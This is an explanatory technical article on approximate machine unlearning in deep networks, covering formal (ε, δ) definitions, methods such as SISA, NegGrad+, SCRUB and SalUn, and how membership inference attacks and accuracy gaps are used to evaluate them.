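# Approximate unlearning in deep networks without guarantees: how it is tested and whether it removes data

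## What is approximate unlearning, and why does it come without a guarantee?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine-learning model. Approximate unlearning is less exact but takes less computation. It adjusts the existing model and aims to bring it close to what training without those examples would have produced. Deep neural networks take the most computation to retrain, but most approximate methods for them have no proof that the result is close.

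In a now-standard example from a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a developer has trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people ask for their data to be removed. Deleting the photographs from storage is easy, but the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, still depend on them. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) pointed out in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* that an outsider may still be able to infer from the network that a particular person's picture was in the training data.

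The forget set is the photographs to be forgotten, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The original model is the network in use when the request arrives. The retrained model is a new network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the usual standard of comparison, though some researchers dispute that choice. An unlearning method turns the original model into the unlearned model.

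The developer wants the network to forget, to stay accurate on the retained photographs and on new faces, and to cost little to fix. These wishes conflict. Full retraining forgets and keeps accuracy, but it is slow. Adding heavy noise to the weights is quick and forgets, at the expense of much else that the network could do. The competition's organisers rejected any method that took more than roughly a fifth of the time of retraining and scored the rest on forgetting and accuracy, as Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*

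Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation later wrote a right to erasure into law. Cao and Yang's method suits algorithms that use the training data only through a few sums. It subtracts the forgotten example's contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, compared with a day for retraining. The method does not suit deep networks, because each update in their training depends on all the updates before it.

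### Exact unlearning and its cost

Exact unlearning produces models with the same probability distribution as models retrained without the deleted data. Retraining from scratch achieves this trivially. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

SISA limits in advance how far the influence of any one photograph can spread. The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate network on each, with no exchange between them. All the networks vote on the age shown in a new photograph. When someone asks for a photograph to be removed, the developer retrains only the network whose shard contains it, so with 20 shards the work falls to about a twentieth. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time,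 and stores the weights before each addition. Retraining can then restart from the last stored state that predates the forgotten photograph, which for a single request speeds it up by a further factor of at most 1.5 on average.

The saving shrinks as requests pile up. Suppose that K examples come up for removal together and lie in random shards. With N training examples and S shards, the expected number of examples to train on again is

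N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a given shard escapes all K requests. With 20 shards, one request means training again on about 5% of the data, 20 requests on about 64% and 60 requests on about 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit of the benefit at about three requests per shard. If the forget set consists of 300 photographs scattered over 20 shards, a given shard has about one chance in five million of escaping, and the developer is back to full retraining.

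Bourtoule and colleagues reply that the useful range is wide enough in practice, since erasure requests concern roughly one data point in a million. That is a fair answer for individual requests that arrive gradually, but it is weaker when a developer discovers that a whole batch of photographs should never have been in the training data.

SISA also lowers accuracy, because each network trains on only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, SISA processed small batches of requests 4.63 times faster than retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, even when an answer counted as right if the true class was among the top five guesses. In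 a smaller test, starting from a network pretrained on public data reduced the drop in accuracy to a few points. SISA must also be in place before training starts, so it can't help a developer who receives a removal request for an ordinary network that is already trained.

Approximate methods work on that ordinary network. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that researchers have come to favour them because they preserve the original model's accuracy and need less computation.

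### What "close to retraining" means

Comparing an unlearned model's weights with those of a retrained model does not show whether an approximate method worked, because training is random. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data with different seeds end with different weights. A difference between the unlearned model and one retrained model therefore does not show that unlearning failed.

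Having weights close to those of a retrained model doesn't prove that the data was removed either. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model in which each training example has a feature that no other example shares. If training starts from zero, the weight on a feature stays at zero unless the example with that feature was in the data. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the example was there.

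The formal definition therefore compares distributions: all the models that unlearning might produce, with their probabilities, against all the models that retraining might produce. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. Then A(D∖F) is a retrained model and U(A(D), F, D) an unlearned one. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues use, U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

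Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

The set R stands for any property one might check, such as "gives this person's exact age with more than 99% confidence". The first inequality keeps the property from being much rarer among unlearned models than among retrained ones, and the second keeps it from being much more common.

Suppose that 20% of retrained models have the property and δ is zero. At ε = 0.1, between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models may have it, so an observer who sees one model can tell almost nothing about whether it was retrained or unlearned. At ε = 5, the share can grow by a factor of about 148, so a property found in 0.5% of retrained models could appear in 74% of unlearned ones. δ is a small allowance for failure. A property that no retrained model ever has may still appear in an unlearned model with probability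 up to δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a definition that limits how much any single record can affect a computation's output. Its versions for unlearning differ in strictness. Guo and colleagues require the bound to hold for every dataset and every removed example, while Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) compares the unlearned model with the output of the same unlearning procedure when it starts from the retain set and has nothing to forget.

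None of these definitions gives the value of ε for a particular method. One can prove an upper limit on ε, or estimate it by running unlearning and retraining many times and comparing the results.

### Why the proofs work for convex models

Unlearning guarantees are easiest to prove when training has only one possible result. Training searches for the weights that minimise a loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on its training data. For logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, the loss is strongly convex, meaning that when plotted against the weights it forms a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ. The bowl has one lowest point, and training that runs to completion ends there whatever the random seed.

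Now take away the forget set. At the old lowest point the slopes that all the examples contributed cancelled out. Removing some of them upsets the balance, but only to a limited degree, because no single example contributes a slope steeper than some limit L. Since the bowl curves by at least μ, a small leftover slope means that the new lowest point is nearby. Regehr and colleagues use the standard form of this result, in which the optimum moves by at most

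2L|F| / (μ|D∖F|)

where |F| and |D∖F| are the numbers of forgotten and retained examples. Removing 100 examples out of 10,000 shifts the optimum by no more than about 0.02 × L/μ.

If two optima lie within a known distance of each other, random noise can hide the shift between them. Adding noise on a larger scale than that distance to the weights gives two distributions of possible models that overlap heavily, and the degree of overlap determines ε and δ. The noise also reduces accuracy.

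Guo and colleagues reduce the amount of noise by first moving the weights most of the way to the optimum for the remaining data. They apply one step of Newton's method, w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ. Here w* is the original weights, Δ is the slope that the removed example contributed (with its share of the penalty), and H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. For least-squares regression, the loss is exactly quadratic, so the step reaches the new optimum and ε is zero without any noise. For logistic regression, a small error remains. It shrinks as the training set grows, and Guo and colleagues mask it with a random term that they add to the loss during the original training.

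### Why deep networks break the assumptions

The loss of a deep network has many minima. The random seed can determine which one training reaches, and in principle so can removing a few photographs from the training set. The number of removed examples doesn't limit the distance between two minima. The bound above requires a positive μ that holds everywhere, and a deep network's loss has none, so the bound doesn't apply.

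Several groups have tried to extend the proofs to such losses. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) found that all earlier attempts required a smooth loss, which rules out networks with kinked activation functions, such as the widely used ReLU. Most also required a smoothness constant that is practical to calculate only for simple models, and one assumed a unique optimum, which almost no real network has. The survey *SoK* (2026) adds that such methods often require a positive definite Hessian, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which may not be true of modern networks.

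*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), whose theorems assume convexity, suggests that similar proofs should work for some non-convex losses, provided that the loss is strongly convex within the original model's valley and the new optimum stays in that valley after the removal. This seems plausible when only a few photographs are deleted, but it is very hard to verify for a network with millions of weights. In September 2026, Regehr and colleagues still listed extending their own theory to non-convex losses as future work.

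Approximate methods are therefore either certified, with a proved bound on how far the result lies from retraining under stated assumptions, or heuristic, with no such bound. A common heuristic is to continue training the original model on only the retain set, expecting the influence of the forget set to fade. Koloskova and colleagues grant that this can cause some forgetting, but it gives no (ε, δ) guarantee. They turned the same procedure into a certified method for arbitrary losses by limiting the size of each update and adding noise, which brings back the trade-off between a strong guarantee and an accurate model.

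A heuristic without a proof may still come very close to retraining for a particular network and forget set. Someone has to measure whether it does, and a good result may not carry over to another network or deletion request.

### A basic test: guessing who was in the data

The simplest measurement uses a membership inference attack, a tool from privacy research that guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues describe the attack as a game in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and must then say which kind of example it received.

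Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a crude attack can just compute the model's loss on an example and answer "member" if it is below a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. If these rates are 70% and 50%, the attack is right 60% of the time when a fair coin decides whether it is given a member or a non-member.

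At 50% accuracy, the attack answers "member" as often for non-members as for members, so its answers carry no information about membership. Yeom and colleagues call the difference between these two rates the attacker's advantage, which equals twice the accuracy minus one. They also link it to overfitting. When the loss counts only right and wrong answers, a simple attack has an advantage equal to the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data.

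To test unlearning, one measures how well an attack can tell the forget set from comparable photographs that the network never saw. The attack will usually do better than chance against the original model. It should score about 50% against a retrained model, which was not trained on either set, and about the same against an unlearned model if the unlearning succeeded.

A score near 50% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an average. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) ran the threshold attack on an image classifier and measured an accuracy of 60%, but nearly all its success came from recognising non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members.

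The average can also understate the risk, which is the worse error for the people in the photographs. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

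## How do the main methods change a trained network?

Most heuristic methods reuse the procedure that trained the network. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An unlearning method can take more of these steps on the retained photographs, reverse the direction of the steps on the photographs to be forgotten, or edit the weights directly without training.

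Let θ stand for the weights, L_R(θ) and L_F(θ) for the average loss on the retain set and the forget set, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. An ordinary training step on the retain set is then

θ ← θ − η∇L_R(θ)

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

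### More training on the retained data

Fine-tuning repeats the step above for a few epochs (passes through the data), starting from the original model. This is meant to make the forget set's influence fade, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that fine-tuning took 6% as much computation as retraining. They used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes.

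Fine-tuning on the retained data does not directly train the model to forget the forget set. The original model usually fits the retained data well already. For example, the age classifier that Triantafillou and colleagues used correctly classified 98.98% of its training photographs. The gradients are therefore small, and the weights change little. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuning in several settings and concluded that it can keep a model accurate but fails to make it forget.

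Jia and colleagues strengthen fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the weights. Their ℓ1-sparse method minimises

L_R(θ) + γ‖θ‖₁

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, and a weight resists only if the retained data need it. A weight that served mainly to memorise a forgotten photograph should therefore shrink away.

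The idea behind the ℓ1-sparse method came from pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. Jia and colleagues derived an approximate bound on the distance between a model unlearned by gradient ascent (described below) and a retrained one. The bound grows with how far the unpruned weights moved during training, so pruning lowers it. In their experiments, fine-tuning made models forget much better once more than 90% of the weights had been pruned, though accuracy began to fall when pruning reached 99%. The ℓ1-sparse method provides some of this benefit without a separate pruning stage and takes about 7% as long as retraining.

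The strength γ has to be chosen carefully, since Triantafillou and colleagues found that the best value for handwritten characters was ten times the best value for faces. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) add that some users may not want a sparse model because sparsity can reduce performance.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) proposed two further variants in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. Both train only the last k layers of the network and freeze the rest. CF-k ("catastrophically forgetting") continues to train those layers on the retain set, while EU-k ("exact unlearning") resets them to random values and retrains them. The reasoning is that early layers detect generic features such as edges, while later layers hold more dataset-specific information. The early layers also take the most computation, so freezing them saves time.

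Goel and colleagues tested CF-10 and EU-10 on a small five-class version of CIFAR-10, with one whole class as the forget set. The original 20-layer network recognised 98% of that class's training images. CF-10 reduced this to 15.6% and took 42% as long as retraining. EU-10 reduced it to 2% but took 87% as long, because layers trained from scratch need many more epochs.

The frozen layers keep whatever they learned from the forget set. Goel and colleagues used a harder test to show that a network still holds much of this information after EU-1, which replaces only the final layer. They offered the two methods as simple tools for analysis and did not expect either to set the standard.

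### Training in reverse on the forgotten data

Gradient ascent works on the forget set directly and raises its loss:

θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ)

An early related method, Amnesiac unlearning, stores the weight changes from every batch during the original training. To forget examples, it subtracts the changes from the batches that contained them. This can work when few batches are affected. When Goel and colleagues used it to delete a whole class, every batch had contained examples of that class, and the subtraction left a five-way classifier that was wrong on 74% of test images, compared with 80% for random guessing.

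Current versions of gradient ascent store nothing and compute the gradient at the present weights. Jia and colleagues found that the method took 2% as much computation as retraining, the least of the methods they compared. It also needs no retained data, so a developer who no longer has the rest of the training set can still use it.

The weakness is that the forgotten and retained photographs depend on many of the same weights, so raising the loss on one group tends to raise it on the other. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore proposed a stronger baseline, NegGrad+, which adds ordinary descent on the retain set. It minimises βL_R(θ) − (1 − β)L_F(θ), where β lies between 0 and 1, and its update is

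θ ← θ − η[β∇L_R(θ) − (1 − β)∇L_F(θ)]

A classifier with two weights is enough to follow one such update. Suppose it gives the probability that a person is over 40 as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

where x₁ measures grey hair and x₂ measures a distinctive hat. There is one retained photograph, with x = (1, 0), and one forgotten photograph, with x = (1, 2). Both people are over 40, and only the forgotten one wears the hat. Training has produced the weights w = (1, 0.5), so p is 73.1% for the retained photograph and 88.1% for the forgotten one.

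For a photograph whose correct answer is "over 40", the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p)x. This gives

- retained: −0.269 × (1, 0) = (−0.269, 0)
- forgotten: −0.119 × (1, 2) = (−0.119, −0.238)

With β = 0.5 and η = 2, each gradient enters the update with a weight of one, and

w ← (1, 0.5) − (−0.269, 0) + (−0.119, −0.238) = (1.150, 0.262)

The probability for the forgotten photograph falls from 88.1% to 84.2%, and the probability for the retained one rises from 73.1% to 75.9%. Without the retain term, the same step would have lowered the retained photograph's probability to 70.7%, because both probabilities depend on the weight on grey hair.

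In this example, retraining from zero weights would leave w₂ at zero, as in Guo and colleagues' linear model, and give both photographs the same probability. The update should therefore stop when the two probabilities match. NegGrad+ gets close after two steps, with 75.5% for the forgotten photograph and 77.4% for the retained one. A third step lowers the forgotten photograph to 53.0%, while the retained one stays at 77.1%. The push on the forgotten photograph is proportional to 1 − p, so it grows as p falls, and nothing in the loss shows when the model matches a retrained one.

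In practice, users heavily limit the ascent. When Triantafillou and colleagues tuned NegGrad+ on faces, their best setting was a single epoch with β = 0.99999, which gives the retain loss about 100,000 times the weight of the forget loss and makes the method close to plain fine-tuning.

### SCRUB: moving away from the original model

SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced in the same paper, compares the network's predictions with those of the original model. The original model stays frozen as a "teacher", and a copy of it, the "student", goes through further training. Let d(x) be the KL divergence between their predictions on photograph x, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. SCRUB minimises

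α · (average d on the retain set) + γ · L_R(θ) − (average d on the forget set)

The first term trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on retained photographs, and the second trains it to predict their true labels. The third pushes the student's predictions on forgotten photographs away from the teacher's. The coefficients α and γ set the relative weights of the three terms.

When Kurmanji and colleagues optimised all the terms together, the loss oscillated. SCRUB therefore alternates between an epoch on the forget set that increases d and an epoch on the retain set that reduces the first two terms. It ends with extra epochs on the retain set to repair any damage. Training stops when the error has risen on the forget set but not on the retain set.

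This stopping rule suits a developer who wants the network never to repeat certain wrong labels. For a privacy request it can go too far, since an unusually high error can itself reveal that a photograph was deleted. Kurmanji and colleagues added a "rewinding" step for such cases:

1. Collect fresh photographs of the same kind as the forget set. If all the forgotten photographs show people in their forties, so should the fresh ones.
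2. Run SCRUB and save the weights after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the fresh photographs.
4. Go back to the saved weights whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

For example, if the final model misclassifies 12% of the fresh photographs, the developer picks the saved version that misclassifies about 12% of the forgotten ones. The error rate on the fresh photographs lets the developer estimate, without retraining, how often a model never trained on the forgotten ones would misclassify them.

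In one test, Kurmanji and colleagues deleted 100 images of a single CIFAR-10 class and ran a simple membership inference attack. The attack separated forgotten from unseen images with 65% accuracy on the original model and 78% after SCRUB, so unlearning had made the deleted images easier to spot. Rewinding lowered the attack's accuracy to 59%, compared with 54% for a retrained model.

Rewinding still uses one stopping point for the whole forget set. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues observed in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) that networks unlearn different examples at different rates, so a point that suits the average photograph will be too early for some and too late for others.

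### Wrong labels and selected weights

Random relabelling gives the network something definite to learn about the forgotten photographs. It draws a random label for each of them and trains on the result, F′, with ordinary descent:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; F′)

This loss has a lower bound, so training can't diverge as it can under gradient ascent. But random labels are the wrong target. Triantafillou and colleagues' retrained age classifiers were still right on 85.6% of the forgotten faces, because these resemble faces in the retain set. A network that had fully learned random labels for ten age groups would be right on about 10%. Users therefore have to stop early or train on the retain set afterward.

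SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, applies the same update to only some of the weights. Fan and colleagues first compute the gradient of the forget-set loss at the original weights. A weight counts as salient if its gradient is larger in absolute value than a threshold τ. The mask m is 1 for salient weights and 0 for the others, and the update becomes

θ ← θ − η · m ⊙ ∇L(θ; F′)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the other weights stay as they were.

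Fan and colleagues wanted to make unlearning more stable. They had found that the results of five earlier methods on 10% of CIFAR-10 did not hold when the forget set grew to 50%, and that one of the five, influence unlearning (described below), varied widely with its settings. The mask reduced that variation. But SalUn still uses the artificial target of random relabelling, and any trace of the forget set in the weights below the threshold remains.

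Papers use the names "random relabelling" and "SalUn" for different procedures. Fan and colleagues describe random relabelling as training on the relabelled forget set alone, while Triantafillou and colleagues add a repair phase on the retain set. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes it as training on both sets at once, and describes SalUn as gradient ascent on the salient weights and descent on the retain set for the other weights, with no random labels. Two papers that report results for "SalUn" may therefore have tested different algorithms.

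### Editing the weights directly

Influence unlearning takes the Newton step that Guo and colleagues used for logistic regression and applies it to deep networks. It again adds H⁻¹Δ to the original weights, but H is now the Hessian of the loss on all the training data, and Δ is the gradient of that loss minus the gradient of the loss on the retain set. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. Jia and colleagues avoid computing the Hessian by approximating H⁻¹Δ from first-order gradients, which takes 8% as much computation as retraining.

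The step assumes a bowl-shaped loss, as the proofs for convex models do, but a deep network's loss does not have that shape. Errors in the approximate Hessian make the problem worse.

Fisher forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed in 2020, adds random noise to the weights. The amount depends on each weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight alters the model's predictions. In its simplest form, the method changes weight i to

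θ_i + c · I_i^(−1/4) · n_i

where I_i is the Fisher information on the retain set, n_i is a draw from a standard normal distribution and c sets the overall amount of noise. A weight with 10,000 times the Fisher information of another receives a tenth of the noise. The noise should therefore fall mainly on weights that the retained data do not need.

Fisher forgetting is slow and its results are uneven. Jia and colleagues found that it took 90% as long as retraining. In Goel and colleagues' five-class test, it took 142 seconds, compared with 10 for retraining, and the network still assigned 94.6% of the deleted class's images to that class, slightly more than before. A follow-up method from the same group replaces the network with a linear approximation, but Kurmanji and colleagues found that it did not scale beyond small datasets.

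Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), from Foster and colleagues in 2024, uses Fisher information to shrink weights instead of adding noise. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, set out the rule. Let I_F,i be the Fisher information of weight i on the forget set and I_D,i its Fisher information on the training data. Then

- if I_F,i > α · I_D,i, multiply the weight by λ · I_D,i / I_F,i, or by 1 if that is smaller
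- otherwise leave the weight alone

With α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD shrinks a weight of 0.8 to 0.04 if it is 20 times as important for the forget set as for the training data, but leaves it at 0.8 if it is only 5 times as important. SSD is fast because it needs no further training. It depends on some weights being important mostly for the forget set, which is more plausible when the forget set is a whole class of images than when it is a few photographs among many similar ones.

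### Erase, then repair

The leading entries in the 2023 NeurIPS competition combined these techniques more crudely. Triantafillou and colleagues analysed seven of the top eight and found that most of them first erase with little effort to limit the damage, then repair the network by training on retained data. Entrants had to process 512 models in eight hours, or about 56 seconds each.

The entry "Sebastian" resets the 99% of weights with the smallest absolute values in the convolutional and fully connected layers. It then trains the network on the retain set to predict the correct labels and to keep the certainty of each prediction close to the original model's. "Amnesiacs" resets the first convolutional layer and the final fully connected layer. It then trains the network to match the original model's predictions, first on held-out photographs and then on retained ones, where it also uses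 the true labels. "Seif" adds Gaussian noise to the convolutional weights, trains for three epochs, adds a much smaller amount of noise and trains for one more epoch.

These three entries erase part of the network and then fine-tune it on the retained data, without using the forget set. This makes them partial versions of retraining that need less compute, similar to EU-k. They can't overshoot on the forgotten photographs as gradient ascent does, because they never train the network to do worse on them. However, the erasure lowers accuracy, and any trace of the forget set that survives it will fade only if fine-tuning removes it. Repairing the network with the original model's predictions, as Amnesiacs does, might also bring back a little of the deleted data's influence, since the forget set helped to shape those predictions.

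Other entries do use the forget set. "Fanchuan" pushes the predictions on forgotten photographs towards equal probability for every age group. It then alternates between two kinds of epoch. The first makes the network's outputs for forgotten photographs less like its outputs for retained ones, and the second is ordinary training on the retain set. "Kookmin" computes the gradient of the NegGrad+ loss and resets the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients. During the repair, it trains the other convolutional weights at a tenth of the speed.

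SalUn changes the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, which is almost the reverse of Kookmin's choice. Both choices are plausible, and the contrast suggests that researchers have not yet settled where in a network a photograph's influence lies.

The two phases also overlap. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that fine-tuning both repairs accuracy and erases data through catastrophic forgetting. SCRUB fits this pattern too, since it ends with extra epochs on the retain set.

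### Newer methods and lasting baselines

Some recent methods give the network a more realistic target for the forgotten data. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's Adversarial Machine Unlearning (AMUN) uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to make a model misclassify them. For each forgotten photograph, AMUN searches for a slightly altered version that the original model places in the wrong age group. It then fine-tunes the network on these altered photographs, using the wrong labels that the model assigned.

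AMUN resembles random relabelling, but it fine-tunes the network on slightly altered copies of the forgotten photographs, each with the wrong label that the network already gives it. This moves the boundary between age groups slightly near each forgotten photograph and lowers the network's confidence there, whereas random labels can force much larger changes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that fine-tuning on these copies does little harm to test accuracy, so AMUN can work even without the retain set. Its success depends on how smoothly the model's output changes with its input, and on whether a retrained model would also misclassify the altered photographs. A developer can't check the second condition without retraining.

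In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) instead train the network to treat forgotten photographs as it treats held-out photographs of the same classes. MUNBa, one of the methods in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, keeps the gradients of NegGrad+ but replaces the fixed β with a bargaining game between forgetting and retention, computing an update at each step that balances the two.

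The older methods are still the usual baselines. *Forget or Fine-tune?*, from August 2026, tests MUNBa against gradient ascent, fine-tuning, random relabelling and SalUn. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) uses SCRUB, NegGrad+, ℓ1-sparse and SalUn.

| Method | Data needed | Main operation | What the user must tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Retain set | Continue ordinary training | Learning rate, epochs |
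| ℓ1-sparse | Retain set | Fine-tune with a penalty on weight size | Penalty strength, learning rate |
| CF-k | Retain set | Continue training the last k layers | k, learning rate |
| EU-k | Retain set | Reset and retrain the last k layers | k, learning rate |
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | Raise the loss on the forget set | Learning rate, stopping point |
| NegGrad+ | Both | Ascend on the forget set, descend on the retain set | β, learning rate, epochs |
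| SCRUB | Both; fresh data for rewinding | Move predictions away from the original model's on forgotten data only | α, γ, learning rate, number of forget epochs |
| Random relabelling | Forget set; usually retain set | Train on random labels | Learning rate, epochs of each phase |
| SalUn | Forget set; usually retain set | Relabel, but update only salient weights | Threshold, plus the settings for relabelling |
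| Influence unlearning | Both | Take one approximate Newton step | Settings of the Hessian approximation |
| Fisher forgetting | Retain set | Add noise where retained data need the weights least | Amount of noise |
| SSD | Both | Shrink weights that matter mostly to the forget set | α, λ |
| AMUN | Forget set; retain set optional | Fine-tune on nearby misclassified versions | Search for altered examples, learning rate, epochs |

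## How close is an unlearned model to a retrained one?

The simplest test compares the unlearned model's accuracy with that of one retrained model on the retain set, the forget set and a test set of new photographs. Accuracy on the retain and test sets shows how much damage the unlearning did, and accuracy on the forget set gives a first indication of whether the network forgot. On the forget set, the unlearned model should match the retrained model's accuracy rather than score zero.

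An unlearned model's forget accuracy can be higher or lower than the retrained model's, so *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the difference with its sign. Higher accuracy means the network has not forgotten enough, and lower accuracy means it has forgotten too much.

### The average gap

Many papers condense these comparisons into one number, the average gap, which Fan and colleagues proposed alongside SalUn. It is the average, over all measures, of the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model. Mirlach and colleagues still used it as their main summary in 2026, averaging over the three accuracies and an attack score. The attack score is the probability that a membership inference attack rates a random forgotten picture as more likely to be a training example than a random unseen one, so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

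In one of their experiments, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and chose a random 1% of the training pictures as the forget set. These are some of the results, in per cent, as means of three runs:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.98 | 75.18 | 75.33 | 49.88 | 0 |
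| Original, no unlearning | 99.98 | 100.00 | 75.52 | 76.09 | 12.84 |
| NegGrad (gradient ascent) | 99.02 | 96.37 | 72.35 | 73.79 | 12.26 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.98 | 75.63 | 66.67 | 59.76 | 7.04 |
| Bad Teacher | 98.20 | 73.93 | 68.64 | 29.79 | 7.32 |
| AMUN | 96.09 | 76.74 | 70.43 | 57.91 | 5.96 |
| SalUn | 98.70 | 77.33 | 67.33 | 51.18 | 3.29 |
| ReGUn | 99.53 | 76.89 | 69.23 | 46.91 | 3.01 |

Judged by forget accuracy alone, fine-tuning looks almost perfect, at 75.6% against 75.2% for retraining. But it misses by 8.0 points on retain accuracy, 8.7 on test accuracy and 9.9 on the attack score. Its forget accuracy fell at least partly because the whole network got worse. The average gap from the figures in the table is

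(8.00 + 0.45 + 8.66 + 9.88) / 4 = 6.75

The published value is 7.04, probably because Mirlach and colleagues computed the gap for each run before averaging. Forget accuracy varied by several points between runs, and averaging the accuracies first cancels differences above and below the target.

NegGrad barely improves on doing nothing, with an average gap of 12.3 against 12.8. It is still 21 points too accurate on the forget set and has lost 3 points of test accuracy.

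The average gap also doesn't show what kind of error a method makes. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a deliberately incompetent model on the forgotten pictures. Its average gap is close to that of fine-tuning, but most of it comes from the attack score of 29.8%. The attack rates forgotten pictures as unusually unlikely to be training examples, so an attacker who reversed its ranking would score 70.2%. A score that far below 50% is therefore not a sign of privacy. Someone who asked for a picture to be deleted would care about this more than about lost accuracy, but the average gap gives a point of each the same weight. Mirlach and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights have no special justification and report every measure separately.

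The ranking also depends on the attack. The attack in the table compares the network's confidence in the correct label with that of four reference models trained without the forget set. When Mirlach and colleagues replaced it with a simpler attack based on the loss, the order of the top three methods reversed. AMUN came first with a gap of 3.41, followed by SalUn with 3.72 and ReGUn with 3.99. AMUN's standard deviation over the three runs was 3.44, as large as its gap, so differences this small do not show which method is best.

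Mirlach and colleagues' own method, ReGUn, takes each batch of forgotten pictures, draws held-out pictures with the same mix of classes, and averages the original model's predictions on them. It then trains the network to give this average prediction for every forgotten picture in the batch, while training normally on the retain set. The six main settings were two network-dataset pairs, each tested with forget sets of 1%, 10% and 50%. ReGUn had the smallest average gap in four of them and the second smallest in the other two.

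This is a good record, but the target is only a rough stand-in for a retrained model. If a batch contains equal numbers of pictures from ten classes, the average prediction gives each class about 10%, whereas a retrained model would be fairly sure about most individual pictures. Averaging also explains why Mirlach and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they took the target from an actual retrained model, which a developer would not have. The original and retrained models disagreed on individual held-out pictures, but averaging over a batch removed about 90% or more of that disagreement. When the forget set was a whole class, differences remained after averaging, and the retrained model provided a better target.

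A more basic weakness of accuracy is that it counts errors without regard to which examples the model misclassifies. Suppose that, of 100 forgotten photographs, a retrained model misclassifies 25 blurred ones and an unlearned model misclassifies 25 sharp ones. The accuracy gap is zero, yet the models classify 50 photographs differently. Accuracy also doesn't reflect confidence, so a correct classification made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99.9%.

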